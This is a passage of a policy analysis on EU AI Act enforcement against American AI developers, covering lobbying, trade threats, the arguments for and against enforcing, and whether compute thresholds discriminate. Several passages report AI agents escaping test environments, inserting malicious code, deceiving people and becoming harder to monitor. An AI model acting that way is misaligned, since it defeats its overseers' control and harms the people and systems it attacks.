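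OpenAI had become more complimentary. In *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026), it noted that it had been the first American company to sign the 2025 code and said this reflected its belief in "clear, workable rules". This account does not fit well with Kratsios's claim that the EU was forcing American companies to sign, although a company supervised by the AI Office has an obvious reason to praise the office's rules.

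Anthropic went further than EU law requires when it began marking Claude's output for users worldwide, as The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* (2026) reports. The Heartland Institute had warned of companies adopting European standards everywhere, but this one concerns marks on text and images and does not affect how capable the model is or when Anthropic can release it.

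OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the code, but the Commission still questioned them about that summer's breaches. It asked how many incidents had occurred and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from test environments, where the incidents began. If a developer argued that it does not, the dispute would be about the Act's scope. None of the companies had made scope a main complaint when they responded to the code.

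### From company complaints to government pressure

Companies can complain to Washington directly, as Google and OpenAI did in their submissions for the AI Action Plan, or through trade associations. On 12 March 2025, fourteen associations sent President Trump a letter, which the National Foreign Trade Council published (NFTC, 2025). The signatories included the US Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the National Association of Manufacturers.

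The associations wrote that the EU's "highly prescriptive and overarching AI rules" burdened American innovation and might become a model for other countries. They asked Trump to use "available diplomatic and economic tools" to deter foreign governments from adopting such rules. They also complained about restrictions on moving data across borders, forced disclosure of source code and foreign attempts to stop American companies from investing in one another. Several of their requests resemble later actions by the administration:

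| Request in March 2025 | Later action by the administration |
|---|---|
| Press foreign governments not to adopt AI policies that weaken US leadership | The US Mission to the EU opposed the draft Code of Practice in April 2025 |
| Shape the AI agenda in bodies such as the G20, the OECD and the UN | The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for American diplomats to promote innovation in such bodies |
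| Encourage governments to use existing laws, with new AI rules only where there are gaps | Kratsios launched the Carolina Principles, which oppose new AI rules and regulators, in September 2026 |
| Include AI in trade negotiations | The US Trade Representative listed the AI Act as a trade barrier in 2025 and again in 2026 |

The resemblance does not show that the letter caused any of this. Vance had criticised the AI Act in Paris a month before, and the administration had already threatened tariffs over EU digital rules, as Stieffatre notes in *Digital and tech industry urges Donald Trump to oppose European AI regulations*. The trade office publishes its report by the end of March, so it had probably written most of the 2025 edition before the letter arrived. The associations did not mention the Code of Practice, so the Mission probably got the idea of targeting it from elsewhere. The Chamber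 of Commerce, for instance, had criticised the code's first draft in December 2024.

The lobbyists intended to influence policy. In NFTC's *Leading Industry Associations Urge President Trump to Prioritize U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), one of the council's directors described the letter as guidance "to help frame" the Action Plan, but added that the administration had already sent "positive signals". When the plan appeared, Richards (2025) wrote for the Chamber of Commerce that it reflected many of the principles in the Chamber's own March submission, which was separate from the letter. Lobby groups like to take credit for such results, but the government already largely agreed with them. They are more likely to have given it details and reassurance than to have changed its position.

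The associations' joint letter also obscures differences between companies. It described European rules as a burden on American developers in general and did not mention that one of the leading developers wanted safety frameworks to be mandatory for companies. Yet the letter was less hostile to foreign oversight than Google's proposal. The associations asked the government to work with companies on voluntary evaluations so that foreign regulators would accept American models, which assumes that those regulators will continue to have influence.

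The companies kept negotiating in Brussels while their associations lobbied in Washington. An AI Office official said in May 2025 that the companies had not pulled back under the new administration and called them "very proactive", Kroet reports, but could not say whether they would sign the code. Signing only parts of it, as xAI did two months later, was not yet under discussion.

The companies had good reason to stay involved. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl claimed that large technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting. The Commission replied that all participants had the same opportunities. Even if the Commission was right, a company that left would have given up its chance to influence the text.

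### The European companies that asked for a pause

Some large European companies also opposed the timetable. In July 2025, a group of them asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years. Kaplan, who cited their letter in support of Meta's refusal, counted 44 businesses, including Bosch, Siemens, SAP, Airbus and BNP. GuruFocus puts the number at about 45 and reports that they wrote to Commission president Ursula von der Leyen because they feared that strict rules would drive talent and capital out of Europe. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, also signed, according to iClarified. The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reports that Mistral, the French developer that competes most directly with the American companies, signed too, and that the Commission turned the request down.

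The letter makes it hard to dismiss the complaints about cost and innovation as American lobbying. Mistral wanted a delay even though it would have gained if the rules had held back its American rivals more than itself. Its position also suggests that American developers are not alone in feeling the burden, although it does not settle whether they bear more of it.

But the European companies' requests differed somewhat from those of Meta and xAI. They asked for more time, whereas xAI rejected the copyright rules outright and Google proposed to keep foreign governments from evaluating its models in depth. Most of the European companies named are manufacturers, banks or software companies, and the AI Act affects them largely through its rules for AI systems in products and services. Mistral later signed the whole Code of Practice.

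## The European arguments for enforcing and for holding back

The European companies that asked for a pause in 2025 were worried mainly about costs and competitiveness. Europeans also disagree about how much weight the AI Office should give Washington's likely reaction when deciding whether to use its powers. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen gave the main argument on each side in *2025 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen* (2025). Defending that summer's trade deal, she said the EU exported over €500 billion of goods to the United States every year and that she would "never gamble with people's jobs or livelihoods". She then said that on environmental and digital regulation "we set our own standards", and that "Europe will always decide for itself".

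The two statements are compatible as long as Washington does not make access to the US market depend on how Europe regulates. Once it does, the Commission has to weigh keeping a rule intact against the trade it could lose.

### The case for enforcing

The European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted the AI Act, and they left the timetable for general-purpose models unchanged when they amended it in 2026. If the AI Office held back because of threats from abroad, it would give American developers a delay that legislators did not include in those amendments.

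Campaigners made a similar argument before the amendment. The *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), published by the digital rights network EDRi, described the Act as embodying an approach "rooted in fundamental rights, consumer protection, safety and trust". Some of the Act's negotiators had already urged Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, to reject any Code of Practice that did not reflect the Act's principles (Benifei and Artigas, 2025).

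At a conference in autumn 2026, Virkkunen said the EU would keep enforcing its rules, according to a Politico report that Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. She acknowledged that Washington opposed international AI regulation because it feared for innovation, but replied that good regulation builds the trust on which innovation depends. Von der Leyen was less specific that September in her *State of the Union 2026 Address* (2026), where she said that "the fate of Europe must remain in the hands of Europeans" in a passage about hostile powers and political division.

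Supporters of enforcement also stress that the Act applies to everyone who sells in the European market. CAIML's *An open letter on the urgent need to regulate digital technologies*, from an Austrian research centre, denies that the EU's digital laws are attacks on "any particular company or nation". If the AI Office excused American providers because their government complained, it would discriminate against European ones such as Mistral, which would still have to comply in full because no foreign government would threaten tariffs on its behalf.

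Another argument for enforcing the rules is that holding back invites more pressure. If a threat delays an investigation, the government that made it has reason to make another. There is some evidence for this, since Greer was still complaining about the treatment of American technology companies months after the July 2025 trade deal, and Puzder dismissed the EU's simplification programme as inadequate. But they may have complained because the EU had conceded too little to satisfy Washington, rather than because its concessions had encouraged Washington to ask for more.

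The EU has an anti-coercion instrument, a law that allows countermeasures against this kind of trade pressure. A threat to use it would be less credible if the Commission were visibly reluctant to enforce its own rules.

The risk argument for enforcement has become much stronger since the summer of 2026. Virkkunen pointed to AI agents that had escaped their environments, inserted malicious code and deceived people. Von der Leyen said in September that the heads of the most advanced companies were telling the Commission it was time to slow down on models that improve themselves. She added that "if the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too" (Soares and Jahangir, 2026, *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means*).

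However, a regulator that relies on the AI developers it supervises for its account of the risks may also adopt their view of the remedy. Cori Crider, who directs the Future of Tech Institute, was "not thrilled" to hear von der Leyen copy the rhetoric of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the need to "pace the frontier".

### The November 2026 open letter

The most detailed demands for enforcement came in a November 2026 open letter to the European Council, which brings together the member states' leaders. Three nonprofits working on AI policy and safety, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote the letter. They were joined by two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, and by researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

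The signatories argue that systemic risk changed drastically during the year. The latest models, led by Anthropic's Mythos, had acquired dangerous abilities to carry out cyberattacks, and AI systems had attacked European computer systems after their developers lost control of them. Uuk summarises three demands:

1. The EU should enforce the AI Act and the Code of Practice in full. The Commission should follow up its requests for information with the rest of its powers as needed, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.
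2. The EU should build the capacity to verify what providers tell it, for example about the computing power they used and the results of their evaluations.
3. The EU should support an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed.

The second demand addresses a real gap, because the provider holds the records of how much computation it used, runs most of the safety tests and writes up the results. If the AI Office cannot check these claims, a careless company's reports can look much like a careful one's, and a company that reports its failures may attract more scrutiny than one that does not look for them.

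The first demand is harder to assess. Each of the Commission's powers has its own legal conditions, so a worrying answer to a request for information does not automatically justify an evaluation, let alone a recall. The signatories also claimed more about attacks on European systems than the Commission had publicly established. That same month, a spokesperson said the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic where the EU had been affected.

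The letter is addressed to national leaders, who cannot order the AI Office to fine anyone but do influence the EU's budget and its response to trade threats. They therefore affect how many experts the office can hire and how much political support it can expect in a dispute. The signatories also argue that their measures would benefit European companies, an important claim for heads of government, who have to answer to exporters and start-ups as well as to people worried about AI.

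### The case for holding back

No EU government is known to have argued publicly that the AI Office should be lenient with American developers to avoid a dispute with Washington, and few politicians would want to defend the position in those words. But commissioners, companies and research institutes have made most of the claims that such an argument would rest on, often to support other conclusions.

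The trade argument for holding back is the easiest to quantify. Tariffs would fall on carmakers, machine builders and others who have nothing to do with AI. An extra tariff of one percentage point on €500 billion of exports would come to €5 billion a year if trade volumes stayed the same, although American buyers would bear some of the cost. The maximum fine for a provider with worldwide sales of €100 billion is €3 billion. Fines are meant to make companies comply, not to raise money, but the comparison shows that a trade dispute could quickly cost Europe more than the sums at stake in an AI case.

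Security concerns strengthen the trade argument for holding back. Von der Leyen said in 2025 that the trade deal provided "crucial stability" in relations with the United States at a time of grave global insecurity. She asked Parliament to picture the chaos of a trade war, and then China's leader standing beside the leaders of Russia and North Korea. She also said that NATO would "always be essential" to European defence. A government that relies on American support against Russia has reason to question whether a dispute over AI model documentation is worth risking that support.

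Europe's dependence on American technology is at least as serious. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, puts Europe's share of the world's AI computing power at only 5%. In The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), 59 European entrepreneurs, scientists and other leaders contrast the tens of billions of euros that the EU has allocated to AI gigafactories with the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies are investing in a single year. Paris Peace Forum (2025) quotes a group of researchers and institutes warning that countries without their own advanced models or the hardware to train them must choose "between dependence and weakness".

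Von der Leyen's strategy has made access to foreign models more important. In 2025 she called European AI "essential for our future independence". A year later she argued that Europe could get the most value from frontier technology without developing it, by using AI in factories, hospitals, farming and self-driving cars. If American companies withheld their best models, those sectors would have to wait or use weaker ones. Members of the European Parliament had mixed views of her plan. Sceptics noted that most of the world's leading developers were outside Europe, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026).

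A large early fine might also cause developers to delay releases in Europe. The rules are least certain in the first years, before the Commission has decided any cases or courts have reviewed them. A company that sees a competitor fined over an unclear duty might release its next model in the United States first and in Europe only after months of legal checks. European businesses that build on the model would fall behind their American competitors, even if the developer eventually complied with every rule.

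Whether American developers would respond to enforcement by leaving Europe or delaying releases there depends on how much the European market is worth to them. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, said in October 2025 that major American companies were complying with EU digital rules because the market was so significant and their margins there so high (Hersey 2025, *US AI companies obey EU rules, lawmaker says*). High margins make it unlikely that a developer would leave Europe altogether, but they are less of a deterrent to delaying a release, which costs the developer only a few months of sales.

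The case for patience is also legal. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, and the summer's breaches happened during tests, so whether the Act covers them is disputed. If the Commission based its first large fine on those breaches and lost in court, it would weaken its powers over every provider. A supporter of restraint could therefore favour evaluations and firm private demands now, and save fines for a case with clearer law and stronger evidence.

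### What dependence does and does not justify

Many of the people who worry most about dependence on American technology want Europe to build its own, not to soften enforcement. The European AI Forum, which represents AI companies through their national associations, asked the Commission in June 2026 for "immediate diplomatic action" to make the US administration reconsider its stance towards an ally. It also called for a summit on AI sovereignty and three times as much public investment in European models. The forum wanted diplomacy to secure access to American technology, which the EU can pursue while still supervising American developers.

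The 59 signatories of the October letter come closer to arguing for restraint. They called the first Digital Omnibus "a welcome start" and urged governments to turn the review of the whole digital rulebook into "binding simplification". But they were concerned with the burden on European innovators, and simpler rules would help those companies whether or not the AI Office enforced them strictly against OpenAI or Google.

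CeSIA, the French AI safety centre, helped write the warning about dependence and weakness, and a year later it signed the letter demanding full enforcement. The two positions are consistent, because a continent that cannot build the most capable models has more need to know whether other people's models are safe. Supporters of restraint must also assume that gentler enforcement would make Washington or the companies more willing to keep those models available.

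In June 2026, the US administration restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for users outside the United States. The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, concluded in *Dependence Day?* (2026) that access cut-offs were no longer a hypothetical risk. European enforcement cannot have been the reason for the restriction, because the Commission did not yet have the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. The episode therefore casts doubt on the premise that restraint protects access. But it also shows that Washington can cut Europe off, and a cautious commissioner might take that as a reason not to give it another motive to do so.

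Dependence can also weaken enforcement less visibly, by limiting Europe's technical expertise. Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the European think tank interface, told Soares and Jahangir that expertise at the frontier, including the ability to evaluate advanced systems, builds on itself. The Centre for Future Generations likewise argues that "technical credibility requires genuine research capability". If Europe has few people who have trained or tested the largest models, the AI Office may struggle to judge a provider's safety claims even with full access and political support.

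### Whether the Commission acts on its words

Some critics argue that the Commission proclaims its independence and then holds back. Bram Vranken, a campaigner at Corporate Europe Observatory, found it ironic that von der Leyen praised guardrails in September 2026 after the Commission had "teamed up with the tech industry to deregulate the digital rulebook". He was referring to lobbying over the Digital Omnibus on AI.

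Rights and consumer groups had objected to the same package that spring. Amnesty International's *Open Letter* called the proposal "procedurally deeply flawed" and argued that it went far beyond the technical changes the Commission was supposed to make. EDRi's *Open Letter* (2026) objected, among other things, that companies would have to disclose less in an EU database of high-risk AI systems. This is evidence that the Commission was willing to loosen the Act, but much weaker evidence of its attitude to American model developers, whose duties were on a different timetable.

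After the summer's incidents, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said that enforcement of the AI Act was "not on the level" he wanted and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-moving technology. He also complained that the Commission had neglected the question of who is liable for harm caused by AI. His criticism is harder to dismiss as opposition politics because he belongs to von der Leyen's own party. Voss blamed slowness and Vranken blamed corporate lobbying, so neither criticism shows that the Commission was giving in to Washington.

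The New York Times reported in September 2026 that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to strengthen AI regulation, given the economic and geopolitical harm it might cause if other countries did not follow. It also reported that worries about competitiveness had slowed the AI Act's implementation and that a lack of staff and money had hampered enforcement. The geopolitical concern it described was about adding rules, so it does not establish that commissioners would hesitate to apply the existing ones.

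The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people days before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). On 31 July the Associated Press reported that the office was adding another 38 people to monitor AI companies, but two months later the New York Times counted only about 40 in the office's AI safety unit. Most of the new staff either had not started or were working elsewhere in the office. A unit of 40 can question several developers at once, but it would struggle to evaluate all their models in depth.

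The Commission responds that it has a strong law and is using it. AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports the EU's position that the Act is powerful enough because it forces companies to assess and reduce risks under threat of massive fines or bans. The Commission opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies, and in October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's breaches. Von der Leyen presents simplification as help for European business. She said in 2026 that twelve packages of proposals, covering many areas of law, were cutting administrative costs by about €17 billion a year.

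The Commission has also shown that it will penalise American companies under other laws. The EU imposed billions of euros in fines on large technology companies in the week before the AI powers took effect, according to McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, and earlier antitrust fines had already irked President Trump. These fines suggest that fear of Washington does not stop the Commission from acting at all. But by then it had years of experience with competition cases and none with AI models.

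The plans von der Leyen announced in September give the critics a better argument. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) lists three AI initiatives, none of which is an enforcement measure: a meeting with the main frontier developers to support the industry's efforts to "pace the frontier", cooperation with like-minded countries on evaluation and early warning, and projects to spread industrial AI. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said that Brussels still lacked "clear red lines", independent evaluation of the most powerful systems, and a credible plan for any system whose developer could not show that people would remain in control of it.

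The AI Office has a similar mixture of tasks. It supervises developers but also convened a forum on the opportunities of frontier AI in April 2026. In July it published the findings of more than 100 experts on how to make the EU more competitive, sovereign and secure in the field (European Commission, *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings*, 2026). One office can do both jobs, but its staff will sometimes have to choose between questioning a company and trying to win it over.

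After the American midterm elections in November, the Commission put more effort into diplomacy. Von der Leyen said that working with the new Congress offered a chance to discuss global AI governance, though it would take time. Virkkunen was pursuing the subject through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. An international agreement would ease the tension between enforcement and trade, because Europe would no longer be acting alone. But negotiations can become a reason to postpone difficult decisions, especially while the president is Trump, who has called the idea that AI threatens humanity's survival a "hoax".

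### What would count against each position

Both camps' arguments imply tests of their claims, though neither camp has published one. The case for enforcing would look weaker if the AI Office ordered changes to a model and its developer then kept new models out of the EU for a long time. If those models reached Britain or Switzerland promptly, EU rules would be a more likely cause of the delay than a shortage of computing power. Supporters of enforcement would also have to reconsider if the United States imposed costly tariffs in response to a decision and the Commission then withdrew it.

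Their argument from risk needs a different test. If the AI Office thoroughly evaluated several leading models and found nothing important that the developers had missed, European evaluations would add little safety for their cost. One evaluation that found nothing new would not be enough to show this, since the office's testers might lack the skill to find the problems.

A substantial fine that led to neither retaliation nor delayed releases would most weaken the case for restraint. Requests for information are a weaker test because they place little burden on the companies. Restraint would also look mistaken if Washington raised tariffs over digital rules or cut off access to models while the AI Office was holding back. The June restrictions are already some evidence against restraint, although they had nothing to do with enforcement.

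The worst outcome for supporters of restraint would be a serious incident in Europe involving a model that the AI Office had reason to examine but left alone to avoid a dispute. They could still argue that an evaluation might not have prevented it, but to be convincing they would need to show that the office had used the time it gained to hire experts and prepare a stronger case.

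## Whether the rules single out American companies

US officials call European digital rules discriminatory, and the EU denies it. Both could be right, because "discrimination" can mean different things. A law discriminates in its text if it sets worse rules for foreign companies than for domestic ones. It discriminates in its effect if identical rules leave foreign companies at a disadvantage. A regulator discriminates in enforcement if it pursues foreign companies for faults it overlooks in domestic ones. Puzder's remark that only American companies had paid substantial fines is about enforcement, whereas Nagrath's point that they bear most of the compliance costs is about effect.

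### The legal tests

Section 301 lets the US government act against a foreign practice that is "unreasonable or discriminatory" and burdens or restricts US commerce, even if the practice breaks no trade agreement. ITIF explains that discrimination includes denying American goods, services or investment national treatment or most-favoured-nation treatment. National treatment means treating foreign companies no worse than domestic ones. Most-favoured-nation treatment means treating them no worse than companies from any other foreign country. The EU could therefore discriminate by favouring Mistral over American developers, or by favouring Chinese developers over American ones.

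"Unreasonable" is much broader, covering practices that are unfair and inequitable even when they violate no American right under international law. The burden on commerce is also fairly easy to show. The Congressional Research Service, quoted by ITIF, notes that the test does not require evidence of "substantial", "serious" or "material" injury.

Washington could thus act against the AI Act without showing that the law discriminates against American companies, by arguing that the Commission's powers are excessive. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks those powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. But the US Trade Representative decides whether a practice meets the test, so a finding against the EU would persuade few people outside the United States.

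Article XVII of the General Agreement on Trade in Services is the World Trade Organization's national treatment rule for services. In sectors where a member has made the commitment, it must treat foreign services and suppliers no less favourably than its own "like" services and suppliers. The article expressly covers discrimination in fact, so identical rules count as less favourable treatment if they modify the conditions of competition in favour of domestic suppliers. A member may set different rules for foreign suppliers if those rules do not put them at a competitive disadvantage.

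To win such a case over the model rules, the United States would first have to show that the EU's commitments, which date from long before ChatGPT, cover general-purpose models. It would also have to show that the American and European models it compares are alike and that the rules favour the European ones. Whether models are alike depends largely on whether they compete for the same customers. The EU could still rely on the agreement's exceptions, such as the one for measures necessary to protect human life or health. Showing that a high proportion of the companies covered are American would help the complaint but would not be enough to win it.

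Thirty-two US senators from both parties have described the principle in similar terms. Their letter to President Biden, which ITIF quotes, said that it stops countries from gaining an advantage by regulating imports but not "similarly situated domestic businesses". The AI Act also covers Mistral, the closest European equivalent to OpenAI or Anthropic.

### The text of the Act

The amended AI Act, which the law firm Osborne Clarke has marked up in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not single out American developers. Article 2 does not distinguish between providers inside and outside the EU, and their duties depend mainly on the model's capabilities, the computation used to train it and its licence.

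One duty does depend on location, because only providers from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative there. This formally treats foreign providers differently, but it applies to Chinese, British and American companies alike. Appointing a representative also costs very little compared with training a large model, so the duty seems unlikely to give Mistral a competitive advantage.

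### Whose models exceed the threshold

The heaviest duties fall mostly on American companies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, listed 33 models that it estimated had reached the Act's computing threshold by mid-2025. Sorted by the developer's home country, with Google DeepMind under the United States, the list looks like this:

| Country | Models | Developers |
|---|---|---|
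| United States | 26 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Inflection, NVIDIA |
| China | 4 | Zhipu, ByteDance, Huawei |
| France | 2 | Mistral |
| Saudi Arabia | 1 | Aramco |

American companies developed 79% of the models but made up only seven of the twelve developers. The first figure matters more for duties that apply to each model, such as documentation, and the second matters more for duties that a provider meets once, such as having a copyright policy.

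The count is rough. Epoch reviewed every recent release from seven companies known to have enough hardware, six of them American, and examined other developers more briefly, so it may have missed some foreign models. When a developer had published too little, Epoch often inferred the computation from benchmark scores. These estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tested the method on models with known figures. It put Mistral Large at 1.1 × 10^25 operations, so close to the threshold that the model may fall below it. Another 22 models were probably below the threshold, but Epoch could not be sure. Some of the models on the list may also never have been on sale in the EU.

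There appears to be no public count, by country, of models above the EU threshold since enforcement began. The writer Dror Poleg charted Epoch's data up to August 2026 and found that the United States and China account for nearly all the computation used to train frontier models. *2026 AI Index*, AI Info Trend's summary of Stanford University's annual AI Index, gives 50 leading models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. Neither source counts models above the EU threshold, but both suggest that China has become the second-largest source of them, well ahead of Europe.

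The American share could fall as training on this scale becomes more common. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the threshold by the end of 2028. But the Commission may raise the threshold before then, as many experts want, to ease the burden on smaller developers. That could increase the American share again and strengthen the complaint that the rules target American companies. If the threshold had been 10^26 in mid-2025, only two of the models for which Epoch gave a figure would have exceeded it, both American: xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

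### Mistral, Chinese developers and open-source models

Mistral has the same duties as its American competitors and has attracted some of the same criticism. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a review of the training summaries that the Act requires, faults Mistral for not identifying the software it uses to crawl the web. Without that information, publishers can neither tell when Mistral is collecting their pages nor block it. The review also criticises Google for covering whole families of models in one document and OpenAI for publishing a summary for one version of GPT-5.6 but not for another.

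The treatment of Chinese developers gives American companies a better argument. None of DeepSeek's models appears on Epoch's list, although the company competes with the leading American developers. A 2025 analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the view that DeepSeek had shown how to reach frontier capabilities with less computation. A threshold based on computation can therefore impose heavier duties on an American model than on an equally capable Chinese one.

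The Commission could correct this by designating models below the threshold, but it is not publicly known to have designated any Chinese model this way. If it did not designate a Chinese model that was as dangerous as its American rivals, American developers could reasonably complain about most-favoured-nation treatment, even though the Act treats all nationalities alike.

The open-source exemption from the documentation duties may also favour Chinese and French developers in practice. Many Chinese developers and Mistral release their models' weights, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models private. But publishing the weights would not exempt those leading models, because the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. American companies can also use the exemption for smaller models if they release them under a suitable licence.

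European businesses already treat Chinese models as substitutes for American ones. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a Chinese commentary on Europe's "conditional need" for Chinese AI, reports that Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its software for managing products. Floxy, an Estonian company, cut its costs by about 92% by switching to DeepSeek. The commentary attributes the shift to low prices and to the US restrictions on Anthropic's models in June, not to the AI Act. But if the AI Office enforced the rules only against American developers, it would add to their Chinese rivals' existing advantage.

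### What compliance costs

There seems to be no credible public estimate of what the model rules cost a provider. The figures critics cite are mostly for the Digital Markets Act. ITIF, using industry estimates, puts the annual cost of complying with that law at about $200 million for each American gatekeeper. It also reports that Meta had spent over 590,000 working hours on compliance by March 2024, or roughly 330 years of full-time work. Google reportedly assigned 3,000 people to a single provision for two years.

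These numbers come largely from the companies or their industry, which have an interest in high estimates. They also relate to a different kind of law from the AI Act. The Digital Markets Act makes gatekeepers redesign products and open them to competitors, while most of the AI Act's duties for models concern documentation, testing and security. ITIF cites a study estimating that the five American gatekeepers lose between $8.2 billion and $18.1 billion in revenue a year, but those losses come from requirements that have no equivalent in the AI Act's rules for models.

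Even if compliance cost $200 million a year, that would be less than 0.1% of Meta's revenue at its early 2026 pace. The same fixed cost would be a much larger share of revenue for Mistral, which is far smaller. American developers would bear a disproportionate burden mainly if costs rose steeply with the number or capability of a company's models, or if compliance delayed releases.

A useful estimate of what the rules cost a company would count only the staff time, outside testing, security work and delays that it would not have had without them. OpenAI and Anthropic had safety frameworks before the rules applied, so their extra cost may be much lower than the total cost of this work.

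### ITIF's argument about the Digital Markets Act

ITIF's June 2026 report makes the most detailed case that a law with neutral thresholds can still discriminate against American companies. Its four authors include Meredith Broadbent, a former chair of the US International Trade Commission. They wrote about the Digital Markets Act, but parts of their reasoning could also apply to the AI Act. The argument runs as follows:

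1. The law names no American company. It applies to any platform that exceeds certain thresholds for revenue or market value and for users.
2. Five of the seven gatekeepers are American, as are the owners of 21 of the 23 platform services covered. ITIF considers this strong initial evidence of discrimination.
3. Legislators intended this result. Andreas Schwab, the German member who steered the law through the European Parliament, wanted to focus on "the top five" companies and not add a European one to "appease the U.S."
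4. The thresholds do not measure market power, which is the supposed reason for the law. European companies such as Spotify and SAP may dominate their markets and still escape it because their total revenue or number of users is too low.
5. The law burdens US commerce through compliance costs, lost revenue and fines based on worldwide turnover.
6. The United States therefore has grounds for a Section 301 case, which it should first use as leverage to get the EU to negotiate.

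The nationality of the gatekeepers is weaker evidence than ITIF suggests. Its report distinguishes intentional discrimination from a pattern that appears in practice without any discriminatory purpose, and counting gatekeepers by nationality can establish only the pattern. The claim of intentional discrimination therefore depends on Schwab's remarks and on how badly the thresholds fit the law's purpose.

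The American share is also high under the AI Act. American companies developed 79% of the models above the AI Act's threshold on Epoch's 2025 list. Under the Digital Markets Act, they account for 71% of the gatekeepers and 91% of the platform services. The complaint about fines also applies to the AI Act, since both laws base fines on worldwide turnover, although the AI Act's maximum is lower and the Commission has not yet fined any provider for breaking the model rules.

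The evidence of intent to single out American companies does not extend to the AI Act. No comparable statement by its negotiators has become prominent in the dispute, and the Act's rules on AI models also cover the EU's leading developer.

The criticism of badly chosen thresholds applies only in part to the AI Act. Computation is an imperfect measure of danger, as DeepSeek's example shows, but it tracks what a model can do more closely than a company's total revenue tracks its power in a particular market. ITIF also complains that gatekeepers cannot justify their conduct by showing that it helps competition. The AI Act, by contrast, lets providers contest their classification. Under *Article 52*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, a provider whose model the Commission has designated can also ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new evidence.

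ITIF also objects that the Digital Markets Act forces American companies to share proprietary technology. That law can require a company to give competitors access to its systems and data. Evaluations under the AI Act raise a related concern, but they would reveal source code only to officials and experts bound by confidentiality.

ITIF's recommended alternative further weakens the case against the AI Act. ITIF favors Japan's law on smartphone software, which applies only to Apple and Google. It says this law is not discriminatory in the way the Digital Markets Act is, mainly because it addresses a specific problem in a single industry and requires some evidence of market power. By the same reasoning, a law on the risks of highly capable AI models would not be discriminatory merely because most of their developers were American. The AI Act would still fall short of ITIF's model in one respect,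 because Japan bases its fines on revenue in Japan.

### A neutral threshold and its likely targets

Any rule aimed at the most capable models will fall mainly on the companies that build them. If Chinese or European developers took the lead, the same threshold would cover them. An exemption for American developers would defeat the Act's purpose, because it would exclude most of the models the safety duties are meant to cover.

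The American side replies that legislators know whom a threshold will affect when they choose it. The AI Act's negotiators settled on 10^25 operations in December 2023. Every model on Epoch's list that companies had announced by then, including GPT-4 and Inflection-2, was American. A legislator who wanted to regulate American developers and spare European ones could have chosen the same figure and defended it on safety grounds.

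However, Epoch estimates that Mistral Large, released in February 2024, was already above the threshold. Parliament and the member states adopted the Act in the following months without raising it. The threshold was therefore probably not meant to protect European companies such as Mistral, though some negotiators may have had American companies in mind.

A future change to the threshold could be better evidence of intent, because the Commission will then know roughly how much computation Mistral and its American competitors use. If the new threshold fell just above Mistral's largest model, and the Commission had no technical reason for it, the suspicion of favouritism would be much stronger.

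### What the enforcement record would have to show

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, although some accounts give the date as 1 September. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, thus describes a distinction based on risk, not nationality.

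Virkkunen told Euractiv, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies about copyright because they had not published a training summary or had not answered informal questions. She said it had asked only some developers of the most advanced models about security because it had already been in close contact with others. She did not name the recipients.

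The training summaries are the best early test of equal treatment, because anyone can check which companies have published one. In August, the AI Accountability Lab found 39 summaries and thought another 20 were missing. MiniMax was the only Chinese developer for which it found a summary, although DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi and Huawei had all recently released models. If the AI Office applied the criteria that Virkkunen described, several of these companies should have received requests. The Commission could show whether they did by publishing the number of recipients from each country, without naming them.

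The AI Office may also have a neutral reason to question American companies more often. In March 2026, an AI Office official said that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). Most of the largest providers are American, so a fair comparison would compare companies that had cooperated equally.

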